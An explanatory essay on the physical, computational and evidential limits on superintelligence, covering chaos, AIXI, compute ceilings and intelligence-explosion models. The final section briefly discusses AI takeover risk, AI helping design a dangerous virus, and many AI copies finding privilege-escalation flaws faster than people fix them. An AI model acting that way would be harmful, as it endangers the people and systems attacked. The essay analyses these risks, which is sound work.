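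Finding a proof of limited length is a problem in NP, since a computer can quickly check a proof written in a formal language. If P equalled NP and the algorithm for solving NP problems were fast enough, a computer could find a proof of any theorem that had a reasonably short one. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow recalls an old joke that anyone who proved P = NP would win all seven Millennium Prizes, worth a million dollars each, by using the result to solve the other six problems.

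AI has since begun to find such proofs without P = NP. Fortnow points to the computer-checked proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In 2022 Fortnow hoped that AI might one day fill in the details of a human's informal proof, but did not imagine that it would find proofs on its own within five years. Fortnow calls a world with most of the benefits of P = NP and secure codes "Optiland", and thinks we are running out of real-world problems that need P = NP, apart from breaking codes. This progress does not depend on the new 3-SAT algorithms, which Fortnow predicts will never beat CDCL.

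This is an argument from the lack of examples, and people may not have attempted many of the tasks that would still need P = NP. Also, for most purposes a good answer is enough, even without proof that no better one exists. For example, an AI system may design an excellent delivery route without being able to show that it is the shortest. Codes are the clear exception, because their designers choose problems that are hard in the typical case and have no useful approximate answer. A superintelligence might fail to break a good code, but NP-completeness alone gives little reason to expect it to fail at engineering, scheduling or finding proofs.

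## Limits on prediction and the pace of experiments

A superintelligence that could finish every calculation it started would still need accurate data. In some systems, such as the weather, a tiny error in measuring current conditions soon makes a forecast unreliable. In other cases, nobody has made the necessary observations, and some would take years however fast the observer thinks.

### How errors grow in chaotic systems

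A system is chaotic if small differences in its starting state grow exponentially. While the gap remains small, two runs that start a distance ε apart will be about εe^(λt) apart after time t. λ, the Lyapunov exponent, is positive in a chaotic system. Such a system can be deterministic, meaning that the same starting state always leads to the same future, but nobody knows the starting state exactly.

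Suppose that a forecast is useful until its error reaches δ. Setting εe^(λT) equal to δ gives the prediction horizon:

T = (1/λ) ln(δ/ε).

Each tenfold reduction in the initial measurement error ε extends the forecast by the same amount of time, about 2.3/λ, because the forecast's length depends on the logarithm of ε. Here λ is the exponential growth rate of errors. If errors double every day, λ is 0.69 per day and each tenfold reduction adds 3.3 days.

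| Initial error, as a share of the largest useful error | Prediction horizon |
|---|---|
| One tenth | 3.3 days |
| One hundredth | 6.6 days |
| One thousandth | 10 days |
| One millionth | 20 days |
| One trillionth | 40 days |

Some chaotic systems are predictable for a very long time because λ is small. The orbits of the inner planets are chaotic, but errors in predicting them take about five million years to grow by a factor of e (2.7).

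Averages can also remain predictable after the details become unpredictable. Nobody can forecast the temperature in Paris on a particular day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, cautions that in some chaotic systems the averages themselves change unpredictably or depend on exactly how the system started.

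### Predicting a pinball

*You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) applies this reasoning to a simplified pinball table. Three disks of radius R = 2 cm stand in a triangle with gaps of L = 5 cm between them. The table is flat and frictionless, and the player tries to keep the ball bouncing between the disks for as long as possible.

Suppose the ball's path would miss the centre of a disk by a distance b. It hits the disk where the surface is tilted by an angle θ, with b = R sin θ. A small error db in the path changes this angle by dθ = db/(R cos θ), and the reflection doubles the change, so the ball's new direction is wrong by 2dθ. When it reaches the next disk, it is off course by at least 2L dθ, which is at least 2L/R times the original error. With these measurements, each bounce multiplies the error by at least five.

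An initial error the size of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, therefore grows to 2.4 cm after 12 bounces. That is more than the radius of a disk, so the player can't tell whether the ball will hit the next disk. Heninger concludes that no intelligence could predict more than 12 bounces, however good its simulation or launching equipment.

Heninger's claim that quantum uncertainty rules out any precision finer than an atom is too strict for something as heavy as a pinball. For an 80-gram ball moving at a metre per second, the uncertainty principle allows a precision of roughly 10⁻¹⁷ metres, which is ten million times finer than the width of an atom. The extra precision would let us predict only ten more bounces, and heat would disturb the ball and the disks long before anyone could measure that precisely. The number of predictable bounces depends on the assumptions, but it is small under any plausible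 ones.

### How far ahead weather forecasts can reach

Better instruments probably can't keep extending weather forecasts by a few days at a time indefinitely, as the formula for T would allow, because small disturbances in the air grow faster than large ones. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that each improvement in detail therefore adds less time than the one before, and that the total forecast range can never pass a fixed limit. Meteorologists have usually put that limit at about two weeks.

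AI has improved forecasts within this range. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) began issuing regular machine-learning forecasts in 2025. According to ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*, these forecasts have errors 5 to 15% lower than those of its physics-based system for most variables, up to 15 days ahead. If errors double every two days, a 15% reduction extends the forecast by about 11 hours at the same accuracy. Forecasting weeks three and four remains very difficult.

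Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, challenge the two-week limit. They adjusted the starting conditions of 2020 forecasts by GraphCast, Google DeepMind's AI weather model, to make the forecasts more accurate. This reduced the average error at ten days by 86%, and the forecasts remained better than guesswork beyond 30 days.

But Vonich and Hakim made these adjustments with hindsight, and they leave open whether anyone could find the right starting conditions in time for a real forecast. Some of the adjustments also compensated for flaws in GraphCast. When they gave the same starting conditions to a different AI model, the error fell by at most 21%. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026) discusses the concern that accurate AI weather models may not reproduce the rapid growth of tiny disturbances, which would make the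 atmosphere look more predictable than it is. The two-week limit is therefore less certain than it was, but nobody has yet beaten it with a real forecast of day-to-day weather.

### Why no device can predict everything

Chaos makes prediction difficult by magnifying the effects of incomplete information. Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, proved a limit on any device that is part of the universe it tries to predict, observe or remember. This limit would apply even if the device had perfect information and unlimited computing power.

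Wolpert describes a device by its setup, which includes the question it has to answer, and its conclusion, which is "yes" or "no". The device can infer a fact if, for every yes-or-no question about the possible values of that fact, some setup guarantees the right conclusion. No device can correctly answer the question "Will this device's conclusion be 'no'?" If it concludes "yes", the right answer was "no", and vice versa. The proof uses the same reversal as the proof of the halting theorem.

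The question doesn't have to mention the device. Suppose a computer in a universe with exact, non-random laws will display its prediction at noon. Each possible noon state in which the display shows "yes" leads to a state at midnight, and these midnight states form a set. Suppose we ask the computer whether the universe at midnight will be outside that set. If it displays "yes", the universe will be inside the set, and if it displays "no", the universe will be outside, so either answer is wrong. Programming the correct answer into the computer beforehand would not help, because displaying that answer would make it wrong. Wolpert notes in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) that such limits hold even in a finite universe without chaos or quantum effects.

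A second device might answer a question that the first cannot. But Wolpert also proved that two devices, A and B, cannot both infer each other's conclusions if each can have any setup regardless of the other's. If they could, A would have a setup that made its conclusion match B's, and B would have a setup that made its conclusion the opposite of A's. With both setups in place at once, A's conclusion would be the opposite of itself. At most one of two independent rival superintelligences could therefore reliably predict the other.

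These theorems rule out omniscience, but Wolpert acknowledges that they often don't matter in practice. For any one fact that could have turned out differently, some possible device can infer it. The theorems are more relevant to predictions about people who can read the prediction and deliberately do the opposite than to weather forecasts, which don't affect the weather.

### Combining incompleteness with chaos

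*Dual Computational Horizons* (Ganguly, December 2025) combines the limit from chaos with Gödel's theorems. It argues that no agent with a reasoning system, a predictor and a partial internal model of both can work out, for every chaotic environment, how far ahead its predictions are accurate. The agent would have to establish that its predictions stay within the allowed error for every starting state, a task Ganguly links to the halting problem. If the environment includes the agent, the agent would also have to prove things about its own reasoning.

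Ganguly claims no new results about incompleteness or chaos, and only sketches the proof. The sketch leaves out how to turn an arbitrary halting question into a question about a prediction horizon, which a full proof would have to show. The conclusion is probably true for arbitrary environments, because an environment can contain a computer whose behaviour is undecidable, but that argument does not involve chaos.

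An agent can estimate the horizon T for a particular environment by estimating λ and applying the formula, or by comparing its past forecasts with what happened, as weather services do. Ganguly's paper usefully distinguishes being unable to predict beyond some horizon from not knowing where that horizon is. A superintelligence could have both problems in an unfamiliar environment.

Ganguly also suggests, only as an illustration, that long chains of reasoning in language models may go wrong because errors accumulate as they do in chaotic systems. The comparison is loose, since a reasoner can often check a step before building on it. A program that verifies proofs in Lean checks every step, however long the proof.

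### How much a few pictures can reveal

Many questions are difficult because there is too little evidence. In *That Alien Message* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, argues that a superintelligence could learn far more from a little evidence than people expect. In the essay, a civilisation with thousands of Einsteins receives pictures of another universe through flickering stars. A new picture, containing about four million bits, arrives every ten years. By the third, its physicists have a good but incomplete theory of how objects in the other universe move.

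Yudkowsky concludes that a superintelligence with a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple, though perhaps not as its leading theory. Each extra bit of data can be expected to eliminate at most half of the remaining probability, so n bits could at best single out one theory from 2ⁿ equally likely ones. The basic laws of physics might fit into a few thousand bits, and a photograph contains millions, so the number of bits alone doesn't refute Yudkowsky's claim.

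titotal, a blogger with a doctorate in computational physics, replies that almost none of those bits have anything to do with gravity. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other so weakly that each would move only about a nanometre in ten seconds. (titotal gives a tenth of that distance, because of a slip in the arithmetic.) A gentle breeze pushes on an apple with billions of times as much force. A video of two apples would show them falling side by side without moving closer together, which looks like evidence against the idea that masses attract each other.

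A viewer who had never heard of the Earth would also have simpler explanations. The camera might be in an accelerating spaceship, or the ground might pull equally on everything. Newton's explanation requires an unseen object about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in the picture. Each additional frame would help less, since it would mostly repeat the earlier ones. The example pictures titotal used, of an apple and some grass, are computer graphics made without any code for Newtonian gravity or general relativity.

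To measure the gravitational attraction between objects in a laboratory, Henry Cavendish needed a 160-kilogram ball, a very sensitive balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts. Evidence for general relativity over Newton's theory came from precise astronomy, including centuries of observations of Mercury.

Yudkowsky and titotal are partly discussing different achievements. A reasoner needs mathematics to think of general relativity, and suitable observations to have good reason to believe it. Yudkowsky grants that a bit carries no information about anything it is completely uncorrelated with. A webcam picture of an apple would be almost identical under Newton's and Einstein's theories, so titotal is right that the pictures could not settle which theory is correct.

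A real superintelligence would start with humanity's records of past experiments, which contain far more useful evidence than three frames of video. The civilisation in Yudkowsky's story also learns a great deal by reading the aliens' physics papers.

### Waiting for experiments

When existing records are not enough, a superintelligence has to run new experiments. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asks how much extra intelligence would speed up such work. He compares intelligence to the pilots in an air force. Hiring more pilots doesn't help much if there aren't enough planes.

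The essay lists five possible constraints. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where researchers have many theories but too few measurements to choose between them. Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict, and Amodei notes that even an enormous increase in computing power would extend predictions of a chaotic system only slightly. Laws, habits and the need to avoid harming people slow clinical trials and much else. Finally, nothing can break the laws of physics.

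In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei describes powerful AI as 10 to 100 times faster than humans but possibly limited by how quickly the physical world responds. Suppose a ten-year project consists of five years of thinking and five years of waiting for experiments. If the thinking becomes 100 times faster, the project still takes just over five years. Speeding up the thinking further could save less than three weeks.

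A cleverer researcher might also spend less time waiting, by choosing better experiments, running many at once or inventing faster ones. Amodei expects intelligence to get around many of the obstacles over time, for instance by replacing experiments on live animals with experiments on cells. He estimates that more than half of the progress in biology comes from roughly one major discovery a year, often a new tool or technique, and that more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. One example is CRISPR. Scientists had known about the bacterial system behind it since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes.

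Researchers would still have to wait for some results. Amodei points out that even if AI helped to double the human lifespan within a decade, people might not know by then that it had worked. Reliable indirect measures of ageing could shorten the wait, but researchers would first have to show that those measures predict how long people live.

Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024) agrees with much of Amodei's essay but expects slower progress, because human failings and legal constraints seem more binding than he allows. That may well be true of the next few decades, but people can change laws and institutions, so these constraints are weak evidence of what a superintelligence could eventually do. The time an experiment takes is a firmer limit, though better methods can often shorten it.

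### Whether intelligence helps with long-range plans

If the distant future is unpredictable, being much more intelligent might help little in planning for it. Barak and Edelman (2022) make this argument about companies and countries in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*. They expect extra forecasting skill to help less as the horizon lengthens, until even the best forecaster does no better than a simple rule of thumb. If so, superintelligence would be far more valuable in an engineer than in a chief executive.

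Barak and Edelman imagine one firm run entirely by AI and another with a human chief executive who uses AI engineers and advisers. The human needs AI only for short-term work that people can judge on its own merits, such as a bridge design or a piece of software. Barak and Edelman doubt that the all-AI firm would have a large advantage, because its extra ability would lie mainly in elaborate long-term strategies that the world's unpredictability would disrupt.

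As evidence, they cite the scores of Swedish men on army entrance tests. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average, compared with 0.85 for heads of companies with at least 250 employees and 0.7 for members of parliament. They argue that top leaders would have exceptional scores if quick information processing were the key to leadership.

These figures are weak evidence about superintelligence. Companies may choose leaders for their ambition or connections, and the data cover only the narrow range of human ability. In the same table, heads of larger companies also have higher scores, from 0.4 standard deviations above average at the smallest firms to 0.85 at the largest. Companies are also "chaotic" only in a loose sense, as Barak and Edelman acknowledge, so nobody can calculate a prediction horizon for them as Heninger did for pinball.

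Long plans also do not always require difficult forecasts. Astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead, while a pinball's path becomes unpredictable within seconds. Barak and Edelman's argument applies best to plans that depend on how large numbers of people will react to one another. A reader of their essay added that an AI would need only one working long-term strategy, so the argument would have to cover every possible strategy.

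### Acting and correcting instead of predicting

Expert pinball players do well without predicting a dozen bounces. Heninger explains that they catch the ball with a flipper and aim it at a ramp that scores points and returns it, which keeps it away from the chaotic part of the table. A commenter in a forum discussion of the essay says that control usually works this way. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* objects that arguments from chaos tend to prove too much, because they would apply equally to humans, who still carry out ambitious plans.

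Someone who can't avoid a chaotic system may still be able to control it through feedback, which means measuring the error regularly and correcting it. If a machine could nudge the pinball after every bounce, it would need to predict only one bounce at a time. Since each bounce multiplies the error by about five, the machine would need at least log₂ 5, or about 2.3, new bits of information per bounce. In general, a controller that makes a correction every τ seconds needs measurements precise enough that

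εe^(λτ) < δ.

This condition does not depend on the total running time. With precise enough measurements and corrections, the machine could keep the ball between the disks indefinitely, even though nobody could predict its position 30 bounces ahead. The corrections could also be small, because a chaotic system magnifies their effects.

Feedback works only if the controller can measure and influence the system quickly enough. AI Impacts notes that people might be controllable even if they are unpredictable, but only by someone who could give them the right input. Controlling the weather would require sensors and ways to push the air in a great many places. Distance also delays feedback. A signal takes 33 minutes to cross the inner solar system and return, and in that time an error that doubled every minute would grow more than eight billion times. Controllers close to the system would avoid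 this delay. Feedback also cannot correct an irreversible decision, such as releasing a dangerous organism.

Feedback weakens Barak and Edelman's argument, because a chief executive can revise a strategy as events unfold and doesn't have to foresee everything. The advantage would then go to whoever notices and responds to problems fastest. The human-led firm could use AI to monitor events, but if a person had to approve every important change, the all-AI firm could react sooner. This advantage would be smaller in projects that depend mainly on slow experiments or construction.

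A superintelligence could therefore carry out many long projects without long-range forecasts if it could measure its progress. The builders of a Dyson sphere, for example, could track each collector and correct its orbit when it drifted.

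## Arguments for and against unbounded capability

Physics, logic, computing time and evidence all restrict what a superintelligence could do, but these limits might be so high that they hardly matter. The physicist David Deutsch defends the most optimistic view. He claims in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that any change to the physical world that the laws of nature don't forbid is achievable "given the right knowledge".

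### Knowledge as the only obstacle

The newsletter *Travelling at the speed of light* quotes Deutsch's argument, which has four steps:

1. Suppose that the laws of nature permit some change, but that nobody could ever bring it about, whatever they knew.
2. This permanent failure would be a testable regularity in nature.
3. Every regularity in nature has an explanation, which is itself a law of nature or follows from one.
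4. The laws of nature would therefore forbid the change after all, which contradicts the first step.

A single success would refute the claim that the change is unachievable, so the claim is testable in the sense that most scientists use. This supports the second step, even though nobody can try out all possible knowledge.

The third step is more open to dispute because it assumes that every regularity in nature has an explanation, which physics has not established. Anyone who thinks that some regularities are brute facts, with no explanation, can reject Deutsch's conclusion.

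Even if the argument works, it doesn't show that anyone can get the right knowledge. For example, the laws of physics permit someone to open a file encrypted with a 256-bit key within a second, and the only knowledge they need is the key. But if the cipher has no weakness, finding the key could take more steps than any physical computer could perform.

Deutsch can answer this objection because the claim covers changes "in a given time with given resources". Opening the file with the key and opening it without are different tasks, and physics may permit only one of them. This answer preserves the claim but makes it much less informative. For example, we can't use the claim to determine whether physics allows a Dyson sphere to be built in 50 years or in 50 million.

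Critics also call the claim a tautology, equivalent to saying that if we know how to solve a problem, we know how to solve it. *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism* replies that the claim is about barriers to creating knowledge. Deutsch told Horgan, in *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*, that only the laws of physics can permanently prevent people from creating knowledge. This claim is substantial because it rules out, for example, a curse on human progress or a fixed level at which science must stop.

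Deutsch makes an exception for lost information. A passage reposted as *The Principle of Optimism* says that every disease has a possible cure, except for brain damage that has scattered the knowledge making up the patient's personality. A superintelligence would face many similar cases, such as a burnt book that nobody had copied.

### Universal explainers

Deutsch also holds that people are universal explainers, able to understand anything that has an explanation. *David Deutsch's worldview*, a set of book notes, divides this into a hardware claim, that a human brain can carry out any computation, and a software claim, that there is no limit to what human explanations can cover. If both are true, a superintelligence could be faster than us and remember more, but it could not understand anything that is permanently beyond us.

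The hardware claim is sound if the person has unlimited time, paper and patience, but real people don't. Someone who read for 80 years without sleeping, at 50 bits per second, would take in about 16 gigabytes. An explanation longer than that might be within human reach in Deutsch's sense but still be useless to any individual.

The software claim requires understanding as well as the ability to compute. A person could work through a chess program's instructions by hand and beat a grandmaster without understanding why any of the moves were good. The book notes defend the claim by arguing that otherwise the world would be inexplicable, and we might as well invoke ancient gods. But something that humans could not understand might still have an explanation that another mind could understand, and some philosophers think human minds cannot grasp certain concepts.

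Deutsch's two arguments therefore give some reason to doubt that there is a fixed limit just above human ability, but no reason to expect that a superintelligence could reach any particular goal with the resources available to it.

### The best possible agent

The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a score for intelligence that has a definite maximum. An agent takes actions in an environment, which returns observations and rewards. The agent's score is

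Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where π is the agent and the sum covers every computable environment μ. V is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment, so an environment whose program is ten bits shorter counts 1,024 times as much. With a suitable way of writing programs, the weights add up to at most 1, and no agent can score more than that.

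AIXI, which Hutter introduced in 2000, is the agent that gets the highest score. It considers every program that would have produced exactly what it has observed so far and gives shorter programs more weight. It finds the plan that earns the most reward on average across those programs, takes the first action of that plan, observes the result and starts again.

AIXI is optimal only on average. In a world where pulling the left lever always gives a reward, an agent that pulls it without thinking will beat AIXI, which has to find out which lever is better. The weights AIXI gives to possible worlds also depend on the programming language, because a program that is short in one language may be longer in another. According to *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), it is difficult to find a demanding definition of optimality that some agent can still meet.

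No computer can run AIXI, because it would have to determine what every program outputs, including programs that run forever without producing anything. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, proved that AIXI's choices are not even decidable in the limit. One difficulty is that when two actions are equally good, better and better estimates of their values may keep changing which one looks best, so the choice never settles. Leike and Hutter showed that if an agent instead accepts any action within a small margin of the best, its choices are decidable in the limit.

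Approximations of AIXI that a computer can run are either extremely slow or much less general. AIXItl, from Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, uses only programs of up to l bits and runs each for at most t steps. Each decision takes on the order of t × 2ˡ steps. With l = 400, enough for a program of about 50 characters, one decision would take more operations than the observable universe could have performed so far. Another version, MC-AIXI-CTW, uses simple models that predict the next bit from recent ones, and samples possible futures instead of examining all of them. It learned to play noughts and crosses, a simplified form of poker and a small version of Pac-Man.

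Even with unlimited computation, AIXI could do no better than prefer the simpler of two theories that predict the same observations.

### How much room is left

A physical machine will stay far below AIXI, so the practical question is how much more capable than today's AI it can become. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) estimates this in orders of magnitude of effective compute. The three work at Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, and describe their estimate as rough.

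| Source of growth | Orders of magnitude | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Better software | 13 | 13 |
| Better chips | 6 | 19 |
| More chips, powered by sunlight on Earth | 5 | 24 |
| More chips, powered by all of the Sun's light | 9 | 33 |

The software figure starts from the human brain, which they say performs about 10²⁴ operations during a lifetime of learning. They assumed that training GPT-6, then a hypothetical model, would take 10²⁹ operations, because that would repeat the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4. If the trained model got as much from each operation as a brain does, its training would still be five orders of magnitude less efficient than a person's learning. They add another 4 to 12 orders of magnitude for improvements beyond human learning, because people spend little of their lives in focused study and evolution probably did not find the best learning method. The total is 9 to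 17 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 13.

One estimate of how efficient chips could become uses the Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit. At room temperature, one joule is enough to erase about 3 × 10²⁰ bits. If one arithmetic operation on 8-bit numbers erases about ten bits, the limit is 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. Chips in early 2025 managed about 10¹³, which is six and a half orders of magnitude lower. The present kind of chip can improve by only about two orders of magnitude.

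By one estimate, AI used 0.1 to 0.3% of the world's electricity, and this share could rise a hundredfold. Solar power on Earth could increase the energy supply about 3,000 times, and collectors in space could increase it another billion times.

The software figure is the weakest. Its range spans a factor of 100 million, and most of the figure comes from the 4 to 12 orders of magnitude for which Davidson and colleagues cite Davidson's then-unpublished work. The comparison with a lifetime of learning also leaves out evolution. A baby's brain already has a structure that evolved over hundreds of millions of years, and an AI system may have to learn some of what that structure provides.

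The chip figure assumes almost no waste within each operation. An ordinary multiplying circuit contains dozens or hundreds of gates that each discard information, which could reduce the six orders of magnitude to about five. Reversible computing could more than make up for that loss.

If anything, the production figures look too low. A share of 0.1 to 0.3% of the world's electricity is only a few gigawatts. The Sun's output is nearly 17 orders of magnitude larger than that, while the table lists 14. Much of the difference comes from rounding down and leaving most of the power for other uses.

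Even a large error in one row would leave a great deal of room, so a ceiling near today's effective compute is hard to defend on physical grounds. But how much capability the extra compute would add depends on the task. With 33 more orders of magnitude, a program that tries every combination of yes-or-no choices could handle only about 110 more choices. On other tasks, the same increase might transform performance. Genewein and colleagues point out that capability would grow slowly if each step forward took exponentially more effective compute, and exponentially if the two grew in proportion.

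### How growth would run into limits

An AI that helps to design its successor could speed up its own progress, and some simple models of this process predict infinite capability at a definite date. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, examines what such growth would require. A common model is

rate of growth of A = kAʳ,

where A is the system's capability and k is a constant. If r is 1, A grows exponentially. If r is more than 1, A becomes infinite in a finite time.

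But the model treats improvement as continuous, while a real AI has to design, build and test each successor. Ord calls the time this takes the "generation time". If it never falls below some minimum, only a finite number of generations fit into any finite period. Each one adds a finite amount, however large, so capability stays finite. Capability can become infinite by a certain date only if the generation times shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them add up to a finite total.

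Suppose that each generation doubles A, that the first takes a year, and that each later one takes 10% less time than the last. All the generations together would take ten years, so A would be infinite by then. Now suppose that no generation can take less than a month. After about nine years A would be 17 million times its starting value, and from then on it would grow about 4,000-fold each year, which is extremely fast but still ordinary exponential growth. If A measured effective compute and the ceiling were 33 orders of magnitude above the starting value, A would reach it after roughly 16 years in total.

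Ord expects this kind of minimum to take effect before any limit on capability. An AI can rewrite the software tools around a model in seconds, but better training takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades. The fast steps cover only a small part of what makes an AI better, so they would soon stop producing improvements unless the slow steps also advanced.

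Progress would then be exponential at first, at the pace of human research. It would accelerate as AI took over the work and generations got shorter, then settle into a much faster exponential once generations reached their minimum length. Finally, it would level off as the system approached a ceiling.

Ord lists several possible ceilings. The highest is the limit of intelligence itself, since even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments. Below that is the best intelligence that one star's resources can support. The best possible silicon chip may be far less capable than physics allows, and the best possible neural network may be far from the best use of that chip. Training data may lack information that nobody has written down. Some flaw in the AI that began the process could also stop progress before it reaches any of these ceilings.

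Where growth stops therefore depends partly on where it starts, so two intelligence explosions might end at different levels. Ord also warns that a measure can go to infinity while the system still lacks important abilities. For example, an AI that never made a mistake on a fixed set of office tasks would have an infinite average time between failures but might still be unable to learn a new job.

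### Whether hardware is nearly exhausted

Tim Dettmers, who developed widely used methods for running AI models with less memory, argues that AI capability is close to its ceiling. *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (Dettmers, 2025) gives the difficulty of moving data as the main reason. Shrinking transistors improves calculation more quickly than memory, and memory now takes up almost all of a chip's area. Adding arithmetic units is easy, but it doesn't help if data can't reach them in time.

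Dettmers thinks graphics processors, the chips that train most AI models, stopped getting much better for their price around 2018. Later gains came from improvements that can happen only once, such as storing numbers in 16 bits, then 8, then 4. Steady progress in AI takes exponentially more computation, and better chips used to supply most of it. Without further chip improvements, costs rise exponentially too. In December 2025 Dettmers estimated that scaling up computation had "maybe one, maybe two more years" left.

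Dan Fu, who leads work on low-level software at Together AI, replied a week later. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises his argument that large training runs often use only about 20% of a chip's arithmetic capacity, and that running a finished model often uses less than 10%. The models of 2025 had also trained on older chips, so the effects of newer ones had yet to appear. Together AI sells computing services and has an interest in this conclusion, but the point about wasted capacity is reasonable. The possible gain is limited, though, because going from 20% to full use would make training only five times faster.

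Algorithms leave more room for growth. Genewein and colleagues estimate that they improve threefold each year, a rate that would multiply effective compute by about 59,000 in a decade even if chips and spending stayed the same. Dettmers expects little from better algorithms, arguing that the transformer, the design behind most current models, is already close to physically optimal. That would be hard to show because it requires ruling out better designs that nobody has thought of yet.

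Dettmers also suggested that Google's Gemini models might mark the start of a plateau. The following year, AI agents proved that solutions to the forced Navier–Stokes equations can break down, so progress in mathematics, at least, did not level off. *Comments on the singularity is nowhere near* quotes an earlier forecast by Dettmers that put the physical limits "a couple of years" away. The argument about data movement is a good reason to expect current chips to improve more slowly, but it doesn't establish a limit for other kinds of hardware.

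### Whether returns will diminish

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad disputes the idea that self-improving AI would quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Such an extraordinary claim needs very strong evidence, and Thorstad gives several reasons to doubt it.

Good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Adjusted for inflation, a billion dollars of research produced more than 40 approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of research on computer chips fell by a factor of 18. A single bottleneck can also stall growth, just as slow experiments can hold up a project however quickly the researchers think.

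But chips kept improving exponentially throughout the period that Thorstad describes, because companies hired far more researchers. AI could supply research labour in much larger amounts. Ord shows how this works in a standard economic model, where A is the efficiency of AI software and the hardware stays fixed. Better software then means more AI researchers, and the growth rate of A is proportional to

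A^(1 + λ − β).

Here λ measures how much extra researchers help when they work at the same time, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Growth accelerates whenever λ is larger than β. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, for example, the exponent is 1.2. Progress can therefore accelerate even as ideas get harder to find, and whether it does depends on two numbers that nobody has measured precisely. The model also leaves out the bottlenecks, which remain a good reason to expect slower growth.

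Finally, Thorstad argues that exponential increases in computing power have produced only linear gains in performance, with evidence that includes chess and Go ratings, protein folding and weather forecasting. Ord replies that chess ratings are logarithmic, with every 400 points multiplying a player's odds of winning by ten. A linear rise in rating is therefore an exponential rise in the odds, and both descriptions are equally correct. Similarly, because the atmosphere is chaotic, how far ahead weather can be forecast depends on the logarithm of the measurement error, so linear gains there reflect how the atmosphere behaves at least as much as the forecaster's ability.

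Thorstad makes a good case against assuming a sudden intelligence explosion. The case is weaker against a high limit on capability, because slow growth can also reach a high level if it continues.

### Whether a superintelligence would need too much energy

Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, calculate that a superintelligence built from present-day chips would need an impossible amount of power. They multiply four numbers in what they call the Erasi equation:

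12 W × (2.7 × 10¹³) × (8 × 10⁹) × 3 = 7.8 × 10²⁴ W.

One estimate of the power a superintelligence would need starts with the power of a human brain and multiplies it by the estimated number of times less efficient computers are than brains, by the number of people in the world, and by three. The population is included because a superintelligence should surpass humanity as a whole, and the factor of three comes from the difference in size between human and chimpanzee brains. The result is about 2% of the Sun's output. By this estimate, a machine that surpassed only one person would still need about 800 times the generating capacity of the United States.

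The estimate depends almost entirely on the second number. Stiefel and Coggan based it on a Blue Brain Project simulation of 10 million mouse neurons in great biological detail. Simulating one second of activity took 270 kilowatts for more than eight hours. They scaled this up to a human brain and added a penalty for the slow speed. Their own figures give a ratio about four times smaller than the one they use. In an earlier preprint, *A Hard Energy Use Limit of Artificial Superintelligence*, they counted only 8 million people, used a different speed penalty and got a total a hundred times lower.

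This method measures the computation needed to imitate a brain's biology, which may be far more than is needed to do what the brain does. For example, simulating every electron in a pocket calculator would take a supercomputer, even though adding two numbers doesn't require one. Stiefel and Coggan reply that any machine as intelligent as a brain must perform an equally complex computation. They don't prove this or show that all the chemistry in a neuron contributes to thought.

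Davidson and colleagues' figures give a much lower power requirement. If a lifetime of learning takes 10²⁴ operations over about 30 years, a brain performs roughly 10¹⁵ per second. A chip that performs 10¹³ operations per joule could match that with 100 watts. Fifty thousand experts thinking at ten times human speed, which is about the minimum for a superintelligence, would need 50 megawatts, as much as one large data centre. If the software were 100,000 times less efficient than a brain, they would need 5 × 10¹² watts. That is more than the world's present electricity supply, but less than a trillionth of Stiefel and Coggan's figure.

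Energy requirements could therefore delay a superintelligence or make it expensive, especially if its software is inefficient. But they are not a good reason to think superintelligence is impossible, and Stiefel and Coggan themselves say it is possible in principle.

### What a ceiling would mean for catastrophic risk

Stiefel and Coggan infer from their estimate that an AI takeover is highly unlikely any time soon. A ceiling on capability can protect people only if it lies below the level at which an AI system becomes dangerous. Groups of human scientists were intelligent enough to build nuclear weapons, so that level is probably not far above human ability, and may not be above it at all. The well-established physical limits are many orders of magnitude higher. An AI that can't predict next year's weather or break a good cipher could still help someone design a dangerous virus.

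A limit on each system's capability also doesn't limit the number of systems. Genewein and colleagues mention an AI that found nearly a thousand ways for an ordinary user of the Linux operating system to gain unauthorized privileges, and drafted fixes for them. No single discovery of this kind requires superhuman ability, but an attacker with thousands of copies of such an AI could find weaknesses faster than people could fix them.

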